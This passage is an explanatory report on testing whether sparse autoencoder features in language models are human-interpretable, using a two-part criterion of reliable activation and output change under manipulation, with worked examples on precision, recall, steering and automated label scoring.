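# Testing whether a sparse autoencoder feature is human-interpretable: reliable activation on a concept and output change under manipulation

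## Sparse autoencoder features and the two-part criterion

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few components chosen from many thousands. Researchers call these components features and use them mainly to study large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They often give a feature a short label, such as "mentions of coffee and related terms". The label suggests that the feature stands for a human concept.

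That suggestion can be wrong, so it needs a test. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used a two-part criterion: the feature must activate reliably on the concept, and manipulating the feature must change the concept in the model's output. The test matters in practice because people read features as evidence of what a model represents and adjust them to change what it does. In *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023), the AI company Anthropic hoped that such work would let it "monitor and steer model behavior from the inside".

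### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the model that Ronge and colleagues studied, "cappuccino" is several tokens, one of which is "app". The model gives each token a vector (a list of numbers, 4,096 in this model) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added.

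Each layer makes two additions. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$, and $h_\ell$ is the stream leaving it. Attention (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at the token "cup" can carry information about the whole sentence before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

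Individual neurons, the single units inside an MLP, are a poor place to look for concepts because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) cite a neuron in an image-recognition model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, they found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends) and Korean text, so seeing it active reveals little about the input.

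Superposition is one explanation for why training would produce such neurons. The network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own direction, a combination of neurons. The directions overlap a little, which does little harm so long as only a few are in use at once. Superposition is still a hypothesis and may not be the full explanation. Bricken and colleagues show with a toy calculation that a neuron can mix meanings without it. Their example has one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts A's token correctly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens,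 and the average loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

There is even less reason to look at single numbers in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space and adjusting the layers' weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space instead.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE finds candidate directions without anyone specifying beforehand what they should mean. Its encoder takes $x$, the vector at one token, and computes one number for each of $F$ features:

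$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_i \cdot x + b_i\right).$$

The weights $w_i$ and the bias $b_i$ come from training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result $f_i(x)$ is the feature activation, a non-negative number that measures how strongly feature $i$ is present at that token. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from the activations:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

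The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, which is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction when it is active. The constant $b^{dec}$ is the same for every token. For the SAEs in Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, training minimised the average over many tokens of

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|_2.$$

The squared distance penalises a bad reconstruction, and the sum penalises activity. Without the factor $\|d_i\|_2$, the length of the direction, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions while keeping the reconstruction the same. When all directions have length 1, the factor has no effect.

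As a toy example, suppose the residual stream has two numbers per token and the SAE has three features, labelled "coffee", "French text" and "contract law". Each feature's encoder weights equal its decoder direction, every encoder bias is −0.5, and $b^{dec}$ is zero. The token is a coffee word in a French sentence, with $x = (3, 1.5)$.

| Feature | Decoder direction | Encoder sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
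| coffee | (1, 0) | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| French text | (0, 1) | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| contract law | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.8 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −3.5 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2.5 × (1, 0) + 1.0 × (0, 1) = (2.5, 1.0). It differs from $x$ by 0.5 in each coordinate, so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The activations add up to 3.5, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.85.

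If the French feature had stayed at zero, the squared error would rise to 2.5 and the activations would add up to only 2.5, for a loss of 2.75. Activating the feature therefore lowers the loss at this $\lambda$, but raises it once $\lambda$ exceeds 2. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe this trade-off generally in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. A larger $\lambda$ sets more activations to zero and loses information, while a smaller one improves reconstruction but leaves features that are harder to interpret.

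A single coordinate in this example can also mix meanings. A token from a contract might have $x = (-3, -4)$, which activates the law feature at 4.5 and the other two at zero. The first coordinate goes up for coffee and down for law, while each feature responds to only one of them.

Swapping the names "coffee" and "contract law" would not change any of these numbers, because the loss has a term for reconstruction and a term for sparsity but none for agreement with a human concept. Training therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature matches a concept.

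Another reason not to assume a match is that the set of features depends on choices unrelated to the language model. Barez and colleagues report that retraining an SAE on the same data from a different random starting point often preserves fewer than half of the features, though the clear and frequent ones tend to be stable. The features also depend on the SAE's size. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) found a feature specific to Brexit in an SAE with about 131,000 features, but the closest feature in their SAEs a quarter that size was a more general one for historical movements. SAEs also reconstruct the model's activations only approximately. The three SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, the largest with about 34 million features, accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

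Barez and colleagues use the word "feature" only for a structure that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. In this report, as in Ronge and colleagues, a feature is any unit of the SAE's wide middle layer, whether or not it matches a concept. A concept is the human category that someone says the feature stands for, together with a written rule for what counts as an instance. The label is the short text that names the concept.

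### Changing a feature

Researchers manipulate features in three main ways, and the toy token serves for all of them.

Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero. Ablating "coffee" turns the reconstruction from (2.5, 1.0) into (0, 1.0), and the rest of the model then runs on the altered vector.

Clamping sets the activation to a chosen value, whatever the encoder computed. With "coffee" clamped to 10, the reconstruction becomes (10, 1.0).

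Steering adds the decoder direction, multiplied by a steering coefficient, to the model's own activations while it generates text. A coefficient of 4 on "coffee" moves $x$ from (3, 1.5) to (7, 1.5), and would add the same amount on a token where the feature was inactive.

Coefficients from different papers can be compared only after checking what each one multiplies. Templeton and colleagues clamped a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum activation. Ronge and colleagues also use the term "clamping", but in their main text the coefficient is multiplied by the old activation and the result is added to that activation, so a coefficient of 0 changes nothing. On the toy token, a coefficient of 2 would take "coffee" from 2.5 to 7.5, and −1 would ablate it. Their appendix describes the coefficient as multiplying the feature's vector, which sounds like steering in the sense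 just given. The two methods give different results when the feature is inactive, because multiplying an activation of zero leaves it at zero, whereas adding a multiple of the direction still changes the vector.

### The criterion and the study that used it

Ronge and colleagues took their criterion for SAE features from *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023), which gives a definition for any part of a prediction model. To count as human-interpretable, they write, a feature must "reliably activate" when the input contains a human concept, and manipulating the feature must change that same concept in what the model writes.

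They adopt this view as a "working hypothesis" and do not argue that it is the only reasonable meaning of "interpretable". The wording also doesn't specify how often counts as "reliably" or how much the output has to change, so anyone who runs the test has to decide both first. Still, the criterion is close to what Templeton and colleagues set out to show for their own features, so it is a fair standard for such work.

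Ronge and colleagues stress-tested the results Anthropic reported for Claude 3 Sonnet. Outsiders cannot inspect that model's internals, so the team used Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. They had to assume that different models form broadly similar features, and their findings apply to Claude only to the extent that this is true.

They used Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs that He and colleagues had trained on this model. They took one SAE per layer, trained on the residual stream as it leaves that layer. The stream has 4,096 dimensions and each SAE has eight times as many features, which makes 32,768 per layer and a little over a million across the 32 layers. Anthropic's largest SAE had about a thousand times as many features as one of these, all for a single layer. Some of the blurred features in Llama Scope could therefore result from its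 SAEs being small.

The Llama Scope SAEs also differ somewhat from the textbook version above. During training, He and colleagues kept only the features with the strongest activations at each token, eventually about 50. This limit already enforced sparsity, so they minimised only the reconstruction error, without a penalty on activity. After training, they replaced the fixed number with a threshold, so that about 50 features are active on average and each one switches on or off independently of the others. They also scaled every decoder direction to length 1.

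OpenAI's language model o4-mini wrote the labels based on text that activates each feature. Ronge and colleagues identify a feature by its layer and number, so (18/9463) is feature 9463 in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". To test activation, they fed the model short passages and recorded which tokens activated the feature and how strongly. To test manipulation, they gave the model the opening of a sentence, let it write 70 tokens with and without the intervention, and read the two texts to compare them. Feature (18/9463) did well on both tests. It activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and with a coefficient of 2 the continuation of "My favorite drink is" changed from a margarita to coffee.

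They fixed the random seed and the other sampling settings, which makes the results reproducible, but they print only one continuation per setting. When the change is small, say from one sport to another, one pair of texts is not enough to tell whether the feature caused it or whether it is ordinary variation between samples.

The larger limit is how Ronge and colleagues chose the features. They examined a selection of examples from more than a million features, and say they lacked the resources to be "exhaustive or even properly representative". A handful of clear failures is enough to support their warning against generalising from others' published successes, but not to estimate what share of features would pass, either in Llama Scope or in SAEs generally.

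## What each part of the criterion requires

To test the claim that a feature stands for coffee, researchers must first say what would count against it. They need to specify which cases to count when measuring activation, and which change in the output would qualify when manipulating the feature. Researchers have defined both parts in different ways, and the same feature can pass under one definition and fail under another.

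### Three versions of the criterion

Freiesleben bases his definition on two roles that concepts play. First, they let people sort things. The concept "metro" applies to the Munich and London systems, and anyone who has learned it can tell fairly well what else it applies to. Second, they let people perform tasks. A child has learned addition if she can solve moderately difficult problems she has never seen before. She may have learned it only in part, for example for positive numbers but not negative ones.

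Each role yields a condition, and Freiesleben calls the two conditions "coactivation" and "functional role". His example is a network that adds. A part of the network represents addition if it is active each time the network adds and if removing it leaves the network unable to solve common addition problems.

| Version | Activation | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Freiesleben | The part activates on instances of the concept | Removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the concept's functional role in the prediction |
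| Ronge and colleagues | The feature reliably activates in response to the concept in the input | Manipulating the feature changes the concept in the output |
| Templeton and colleagues | When the feature is active, the concept is reliably present in the context | Intervening on the activation produces relevant behavior |

Bricken and colleagues had already stated two similar conditions in 2023. They wanted a description of when each feature is active that makes sense on diverse data, and downstream effects consistent with that description. They also noted that testing the effects separately provides a fresh check on an interpretation, because SAE training uses the model's activations but not the features' effects on the output.

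There is also a philosophical case for having two parts. According to Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, theories of what a mental state represents mostly rely on the information it carries, how the system uses it, or both. Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Theories based on use handle abstract concepts better but often leave open which of several things a state represents.

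### Two directions of "reliably"

The three versions of the activation part look alike, but they don't all run in the same direction. Write $A$ for "the feature is active" and $C$ for "the concept is present". Then

$$\text{recall} = P(A \mid C), \qquad \text{precision} = P(C \mid A).$$

Recall is the share of the concept's instances on which the feature is active. Freiesleben and Ronge and colleagues ask about recall, while Templeton and colleagues ask about precision, the share of the feature's activations at which the concept is present.

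Templeton and colleagues call this precision "specificity". A 2024 forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, defines it as p(feature is relevant | feature activates). The word is easy to misread, because in medicine and statistics specificity means the share of negative cases on which a test stays negative. Ronge and colleagues also report a "specificity" check, but they wrote sentences related to coffee to varying degrees and measured the activation on each. Because that procedure starts from the text, it cannot give the precision that Templeton and colleagues meant.

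Suppose a million tokens of text include 1,000 about coffee. One feature is active on 100 tokens, all about coffee, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 10%. Another is active on 50,000 tokens, including all 1,000 about coffee, so its precision is 2% and its recall is 100%. The narrow feature satisfies the activation claim of Templeton and colleagues, and the broad one satisfies Freiesleben's coactivation condition as he words it, but few people would call either one "the coffee feature". A feature active on every token would have perfect recall for every concept.

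Freiesleben doesn't seem to want that result, because the evidence he examines penalises both kinds of error. It comes from network dissection, a method that David Bau and colleagues developed for image networks in 2017. They compared the region of an image where a unit is most active with the region where people had marked a concept, and divided the overlap of the two regions by their combined area. With precision $P$ and recall $R$, this score is

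$$\text{IoU} = \frac{1}{1/P + 1/R - 1}.$$

Freiesleben objects that even the best units on display scored only 30%, and that the method counts a unit as matching a concept from 4% upward without further explanation of that threshold. If precision and recall are equal, each is about 46% at a score of 30% and about 8% at a score of 4%. A unit could also score 4% with perfect precision and a recall of 4%. It is better to report precision and recall separately, because the combined score doesn't show which of them is low.

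A test needs to measure both precision and recall because people draw conclusions both when a feature is active and when it is inactive. Someone who sees the "code error" feature of Templeton and colleagues active and concludes that the model has encountered a bug is relying on the feature's precision. They rely on its recall if they take its inactivity to mean that there is no bug.

Templeton and colleagues give two reasons why they had more trouble with recall, which they call sensitivity. It is hard to generate text about a concept without bias, and a feature may represent something narrower than its label, so that it won't respond to everything the label covers. They suspect, for instance, that many features represent different kinds of code error. This is a fair reason not to expect high recall from one feature, but if the feature covers only some errors, the claim that it represents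 "errors in code" is still too broad. The tester should name the narrower kind and measure again.

### How much has to change

The versions differ in how strong an effect manipulation must have. Freiesleben's version requires a task, such as a set of addition problems, because a functional role is something the concept enables the model to do. Read literally, "takes away or changes" includes any change in performance, but his example is much stricter because the network loses the ability altogether.

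Ronge and colleagues don't require a task, only a difference in how the concept appears in the output, such as a continuation about coffee instead of margaritas. Templeton and colleagues refer to "relevant" behavior, which is the weakest standard because a reader can decide what is relevant after seeing the text. When they clamped their "transit infrastructure" feature to a high value, the model's advice for getting to a nearby grocery store mentioned a bridge. A bridge is transit infrastructure, so this result also meets the stricter wording. If the advice had mentioned rush hour instead, someone could still have called it relevant, even though rush hour isn't infrastructure.

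Turning a feature up can show that it can produce the concept, while ablating it can show that the model depends on it. Templeton and colleagues found that the code-error feature activates on bugs, and noted that this did not establish any effect on behavior. They then gave the model correct code and clamped the feature to three times its maximum activation, and the model produced an error message. When they gave it code with a bug and clamped the feature to minus five times its maximum, the model predicted the output that the code would have given without the bug. These results are strong evidence that the feature influences the output in both directions. However, the negative clamp isn't an ablation, because the feature's activation can never be negative on its own, and setting it to zero could have a much smaller effect.

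### Hard cases

The differences matter most for features that do only part of what people expect, or do it in an unusual way. The table applies each version, as worded, to five such features.

| Feature | Freiesleben | Ronge and colleagues | Templeton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the concept, but nothing later uses it | Fails on manipulation | Fails on manipulation | Fails on manipulation |
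| Active just before the model writes a word, but not when it reads the word | Fails on activation | Fails on activation | Passes if the "context" includes the next word |
| Active on the concept, and makes the model mention it less | Passes | Passes | Passes if a drop counts as relevant |
| Active when the model copies earlier text | Passes, like his addition example | Passes only if repeating text counts as the concept | Passes |
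| Active on the concept, but other parts carry the same information | Passes if turning it up has an effect; fails the standard of his addition example | Passes if turning it up has an effect | Passes if turning it up has an effect |

A feature can detect a concept without the system ever using it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four properties of an internal state: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, the information is in a format that later stages could use, and the system uses it. A state can have the first three without the fourth. Many machine-learning researchers would still call such a state a representation, since they apply the word to any state that carries information. It fails the two-part criterion, but only relative to the outputs someone checked. As Baker and colleagues point out, memory can delay an effect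 on behavior, so an unchanged next sentence doesn't prove that a feature is never used.

A tester can also misjudge features that predict the next word. Templeton and colleagues recall that some features in Bricken and colleagues' small model predicted biology nouns after "the" in biological text. The noun isn't in the input yet at "the", so a tester who looks for it there will record a false activation. The tester can avoid this by restating the concept as "a biology noun comes next" and marking the token before each noun as the instance.

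None of the versions specifies which way the output has to change, so a feature that suppresses a concept passes too easily. For example, a feature might activate once a text has mentioned coffee and make a second mention less likely. It changes the concept in the output, as the criterion requires, but turning it up to make the model mention coffee more would have the opposite effect. The prediction therefore has to include a direction.

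Copied text can be about any topic and need not contain the word "copy". A feature for an operation like copying could be tested the way Templeton and colleagues tested their addition feature. That feature activates on the names of functions that add, even when a function adds only by calling another function, and stays inactive on functions that multiply. When they clamped it to five times its maximum on code that multiplies 1 by 2, the model gave the answer 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. The answer would be evidence that the model performed addition even without the explanation. For copying, a tester could count how often the output repeats a sequence from earlier in the text.

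Duplicated information is most relevant to Freiesleben's skepticism about single units. He cites follow-up experiments to network dissection in which removing units reduced performance on particular image classes by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. In one network, up to 37 units matched the concept "airplane". Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 would probably reduce the network's ability to detect airplanes only slightly, and he counts this as evidence against the units representing the concept.

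That inference is weak because small effects from single removals are compatible with a large joint effect. If any one of the 37 units were enough to detect an airplane, the network would still detect airplanes after losing any single unit, but not after losing all 37. Only removing the whole group can show whether the joint effect is large. Small effects from single removals do count against the idea that the network stores the concept in one particular unit. If ablating an SAE feature has no effect, either nothing uses the feature or something else does the same job. Turning the feature up helps to distinguish these explanations, since a moderate increase in an unused feature should change very little.

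### When activation is a mistake

No feature is likely to have perfect precision, so a tester will find some activations where the concept is absent. These activations may show that the label is wrong, or the model may have made an error, just as a person who has the concept of a snake can still mistake a rope for one.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws three criteria for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property.

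For information, Harding uses probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property off a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the mutual information

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

is high enough. Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property $Z$, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activations $h$ are known. This is a weaker condition than coactivation. A feature that was active on every token except those about coffee would carry as much information about coffee as one that was active on those tokens alone, but its precision and recall for coffee would both be zero.

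Harding's condition on use is stricter than the manipulation part of the criterion. The intervention has to reduce the information about one property, leave information about all others nearly unchanged, and make the system worse at its task. For example, BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, prefers "waves" to "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us", perhaps because it represents "man" as singular. If an intervention on that information makes the two verbs equally likely, the result doesn't by itself confirm this explanation, because the intervention may also have disrupted the model's analysis of the sentence's grammar, which would be enough to produce the same result. Harding concedes that leaving everything else unchanged is demanding, and expects researchers to relax this condition in practice.

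Harding would test for misrepresentation by moving the activation toward the truth and checking whether the output improves. The same idea can be applied to feature 29/30028 from Ronge and colleagues, which is labeled "references to coffee" but also activates on "coffin". If that activation misrepresented coffins as coffee, suppressing the feature should improve what the model writes about coffins. Ronge and colleagues steered the feature with a coefficient of −20 on a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something. The unsteered model wrote about a coffin, while the steered model avoided that word and used "casket" and similar words instead. The feature therefore seems to track the letters "coff", so its label is wrong and its activation on "coffin" was probably not a mistake about coffee.

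It is less clear whether misrepresentation belongs in the criterion. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, leaves it out of a list of four conditions: a state carries information about something, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behavior related to that thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior. Harding includes misrepresentation because it explains failure, as representation explains success. Yetman replies that accuracy alone explains neither outcome, since a driver who reads an accurate map of Toronto upside down will fail reliably, and one whose map is right only about the highways can succeed by staying on them.

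This reply counts against Harding's motivation more than against the criterion, which requires only that error be possible, and both maps could be wrong about something. Chalmers suggests that the possibility of misrepresentation is a condition any adequate theory has to meet, more than a way of finding out what a state represents. That seems the right role for it in testing features. A feature can pass without the tester finding a mistake, but the tester should investigate false activations before deciding what they mean.

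Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto helps its owner get between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Similarly, if manipulating a feature changes what the model says about coffee only in sentences about favorite drinks, the tester has shown less than the label "coffee" implies.

### Behavior and concepts

A feature can pass both parts and still not stand for the concept in its label. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for sycophancy, the habit of flattering people or telling them what they want to hear. Chalmers points out that a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. Sycophancy seems to be a behavioral disposition or character trait, and a feature might track or produce it without standing for the concept, much as a raised pulse accompanies nervousness.

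To test whether a feature tracks sycophantic behavior, the instances should be flattering replies. A test of whether it tracks the concept of sycophancy should also include text that mentions flattery without flattering anyone, such as an encyclopedia entry on sycophancy and a neutral remark that a courtier was a flatterer. A feature that is active only on flattery itself would support only the claim about behavior, though that may be all a developer needs to make a model flatter less.

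### What to write down first

Before looking at any results, the tester needs to write down five things, beginning with the concept and a rule for what counts as an instance of it. A tester who chose the rule afterwards could pick one that excludes the feature's misses. For example, in a passage about a café, the coffee feature (18/9463) did not activate on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema". If the rule is "words for coffee drinks", "ristretto" is a miss but "portafilter", a part of an espresso machine, is not. If the rule is "anything to do with making coffee", all three are misses. The rule also has to specify whether it applies to single tokens or whole passages, and whether it covers text the model reads, text it is about to write, or both.

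The test also needs rival hypotheses, each with inputs on which it makes a different prediction. Ronge and colleagues examined feature 18/14711, labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It also activated on exposure in photography, and steering it down suppressed that sense too. Their possible explanations are that the feature combines several concepts, that the label is wrong, or that the steering failed. Listing "the word 'exposure' in any sense" as a rival beforehand would have made the result clearer, since both observations fit that hypothesis and neither fits the label.

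Researchers also have to specify the range of inputs, because precision depends on how common the concept is among them. The broad feature from the earlier example was active on all 1,000 coffee tokens and on 49,000 of the 999,000 others, so its precision was 2%. In a test set with 1,000 coffee tokens and 1,000 others, it would be active on only about 49 of the others, and its precision would be 95%. Both figures are correct, but only the 2% figure shows how often the feature's activations in ordinary text fall on coffee tokens.

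For manipulation, the tester should name the intervention, the prompts and the expected change, including its direction. For example, the tester might predict that clamping the feature up will make mentions of coffee more frequent and ablating it will make them less frequent. Results could contradict this prediction, but they could hardly contradict a vaguer one, such as that the output will change in a coffee-related way. Following Harding, it also helps to list what should stay the same, such as mentions of tea or the grammar of the text.

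Finally, the criterion leaves open the pass marks for precision and recall. These should follow from the intended use. An alarm needs high recall, while a feature used as evidence needs high precision. The marks also depend on the threshold above which an activation counts. Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little, and *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* adds that a higher threshold removes false alarms but misses more real cases. Precision and recall must therefore be measured at the same threshold. Otherwise a feature could pass by meeting the precision mark at a high threshold and the recall mark at a low one, without meeting both at any single threshold.

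## Labels drawn from examples

For most SAE features, a language model supplies the concept to be tested. The model reads passages on which the feature was active, usually those with the strongest activations, and writes a short phrase describing what they have in common. This label is a hypothesis. Researchers usually attach a score to it, which makes it look tested, but most of these scores cover only some of the activation part of the criterion and none of the manipulation part.

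### Explain, simulate and score

The procedure goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), who in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. The forum post *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives* applied it to features learned with a sparsity penalty, using these steps:

1. Run the model on a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 web texts, and keep the 20 fragments with the highest average activation.
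2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20, with the activation at every token, and ask when the feature is active. The answer is the label.
3. Show GPT-3.5 the label and ten other fragments, five with high activations and five random ones. GPT-3.5 "simulates" the feature by predicting its activation at every token.
4. Correlate the predictions with the real activations.

With $a_t$ for the real activation at token $t$, $\hat a_t$ for the predicted one, and bars for averages, the score is the Pearson correlation

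$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}.$$

In a hypothetical six-token fragment, the real and predicted activations of a feature labelled "coffee drinks" both average 2.

| Token | Real | Predicted | Real minus 2 | Predicted minus 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| had | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
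| espresso | 8 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| and | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| biscotti | 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| outside | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

The products add up to 56. The squared deviations add up to 56 for the real activations and 80 for the predicted ones, so $r = 56/\sqrt{56 \times 80} \approx 0.84$.

That score is high for a mediocre prediction. The feature was active on two tokens, and the simulator also predicted activity on two, but only one of its predictions was correct. The correlation is still high because the largest activation dominates the sums. Multiplying every prediction by ten would not change the score, because it measures whether the predicted pattern is right, regardless of scale.

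In its announcement of the same title, OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the label accounted for most of the neuron's behavior when it was most active. OpenAI also said that the method does not explain a neuron's downstream effects. A neuron that activates on periods could be helping the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and it would get the same label in either case.

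The choice of fragments causes a further problem. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". The error affects the score only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score even though the neuron does not activate on half of what the label covers.

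A simulator can also score higher if it knows which passages activate the neuron most strongly. The files that OpenAI released list each neuron's top passages first. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, scored a rule that ignores the label and predicts activity throughout the first five passages. On 400 neurons, the rule reached an average correlation of 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, which somewhat inflates its score, but a label's score is weak evidence for the label if a rule that ignores the label can beat it.

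### The label as a classifier

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced simulation with yes-or-no questions. SAE features are inactive on nearly all text, so they argued that a label should above all separate passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. Their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote each label from 40 activating passages of 32 tokens. A scorer model then read the label and answered one of two questions:

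- In detection, it decides whether a whole passage activates the feature.
- In fuzzing, it sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature.

A label that names the right words but misses the context those words need to activate the feature can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so comparing the two scores can help show what the label is missing. Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B would cost an estimated $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

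EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. EleutherAI describes the broad label as having high recall and low precision, because it treats the label as a prediction of when the feature activates. The criterion treats the feature as a detector of the concept, which swaps precision and recall. As a detector of the word "stop", the feature has perfect precision, since "stop" is there whenever it activates, and low recall, since it misses most uses of the word.

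Detection gives a fair estimate of the feature's precision if the activating passages come from the whole range of activations. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 inactive ones. Recall is harder to estimate because few random inactive passages contain the concept. Sampling 100 inactive passages raises the chance of catching the "2001" error from 0.5% to about 9.5%. To measure recall, a tester has to search specifically for instances of the concept.

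### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues also proposed one score that does concern the output. They let the model write text with and without an intervention on the feature, and asked how much more probable the label $z$ becomes for a scorer model that has read the altered text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{text with intervention})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{text without})\right].$$

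If the altered text raises the label's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, $S$ is ln 100, or about 4.6. A strong enough intervention could make the model repeat the same few words, and such text is easy to describe. The researchers therefore compared interventions only at equal strength, measured by how far each one shifts the model's next-token probabilities.

The intervention score is useful because some features have effects that are easy to name even though they look meaningless from their inputs. For example, turning up one feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, makes the model write words about reputation, but the passages that activate the feature have no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. Across features, the fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation.

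This is still not the two-part test, which requires the same concept in both parts. The labels that Paulo and colleagues scored by intervention were written from the effects of interventions, while the labels they scored by fuzzing came from activating passages. A feature could therefore score well on both with two different concepts.

| Score | What it shows about activation | What it shows about manipulation |
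|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Precision, mainly for strong activations; very little about recall | Nothing |
| Detection | Precision for whole passages; recall only if the inactive passages include instances of the concept | Nothing |
| Fuzzing | The same for single tokens | Nothing |
| Intervention scoring | Nothing | Whether the output moves toward the label |

### Labelling in 2026

The basic design has changed little. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini Flash to write labels and score them by simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth measure called purity. For purity, a model grades how well ordinary passages fit the label, and the score is high if the passages that fit best also activate the feature most. Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features, runs a version of the software by Paulo and colleagues. The process is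 cheap enough for routine use. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), labeling 540 features cost about $5, and scoring them by detection and fuzzing cost about $45.

Labels written by language models have probably improved. In 2023 OpenAI found that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did, but a year later Paulo and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them about as well as a human.

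Newer work gives the task to AI agents that can run their own experiments. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) proposes, refines and ranks hypotheses about a feature in Gemma 2 2B, running code as it works. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) reversed the task. They gave agents a concept, such as Portuguese text, and had them find the best feature for it among 131,072 by writing passages and measuring the activations. At finding features that separate the concept from similar text, the best agent scored 92.9 out of 100, close to the experts' 98.9. When Tan and colleagues steered with the chosen features, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts 57.8. The agents could measure activations but could not try steering, so the gap is a good indication that a feature's activations are a poor predictor of its effect.

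### Weak activations, narrow data and circular checks

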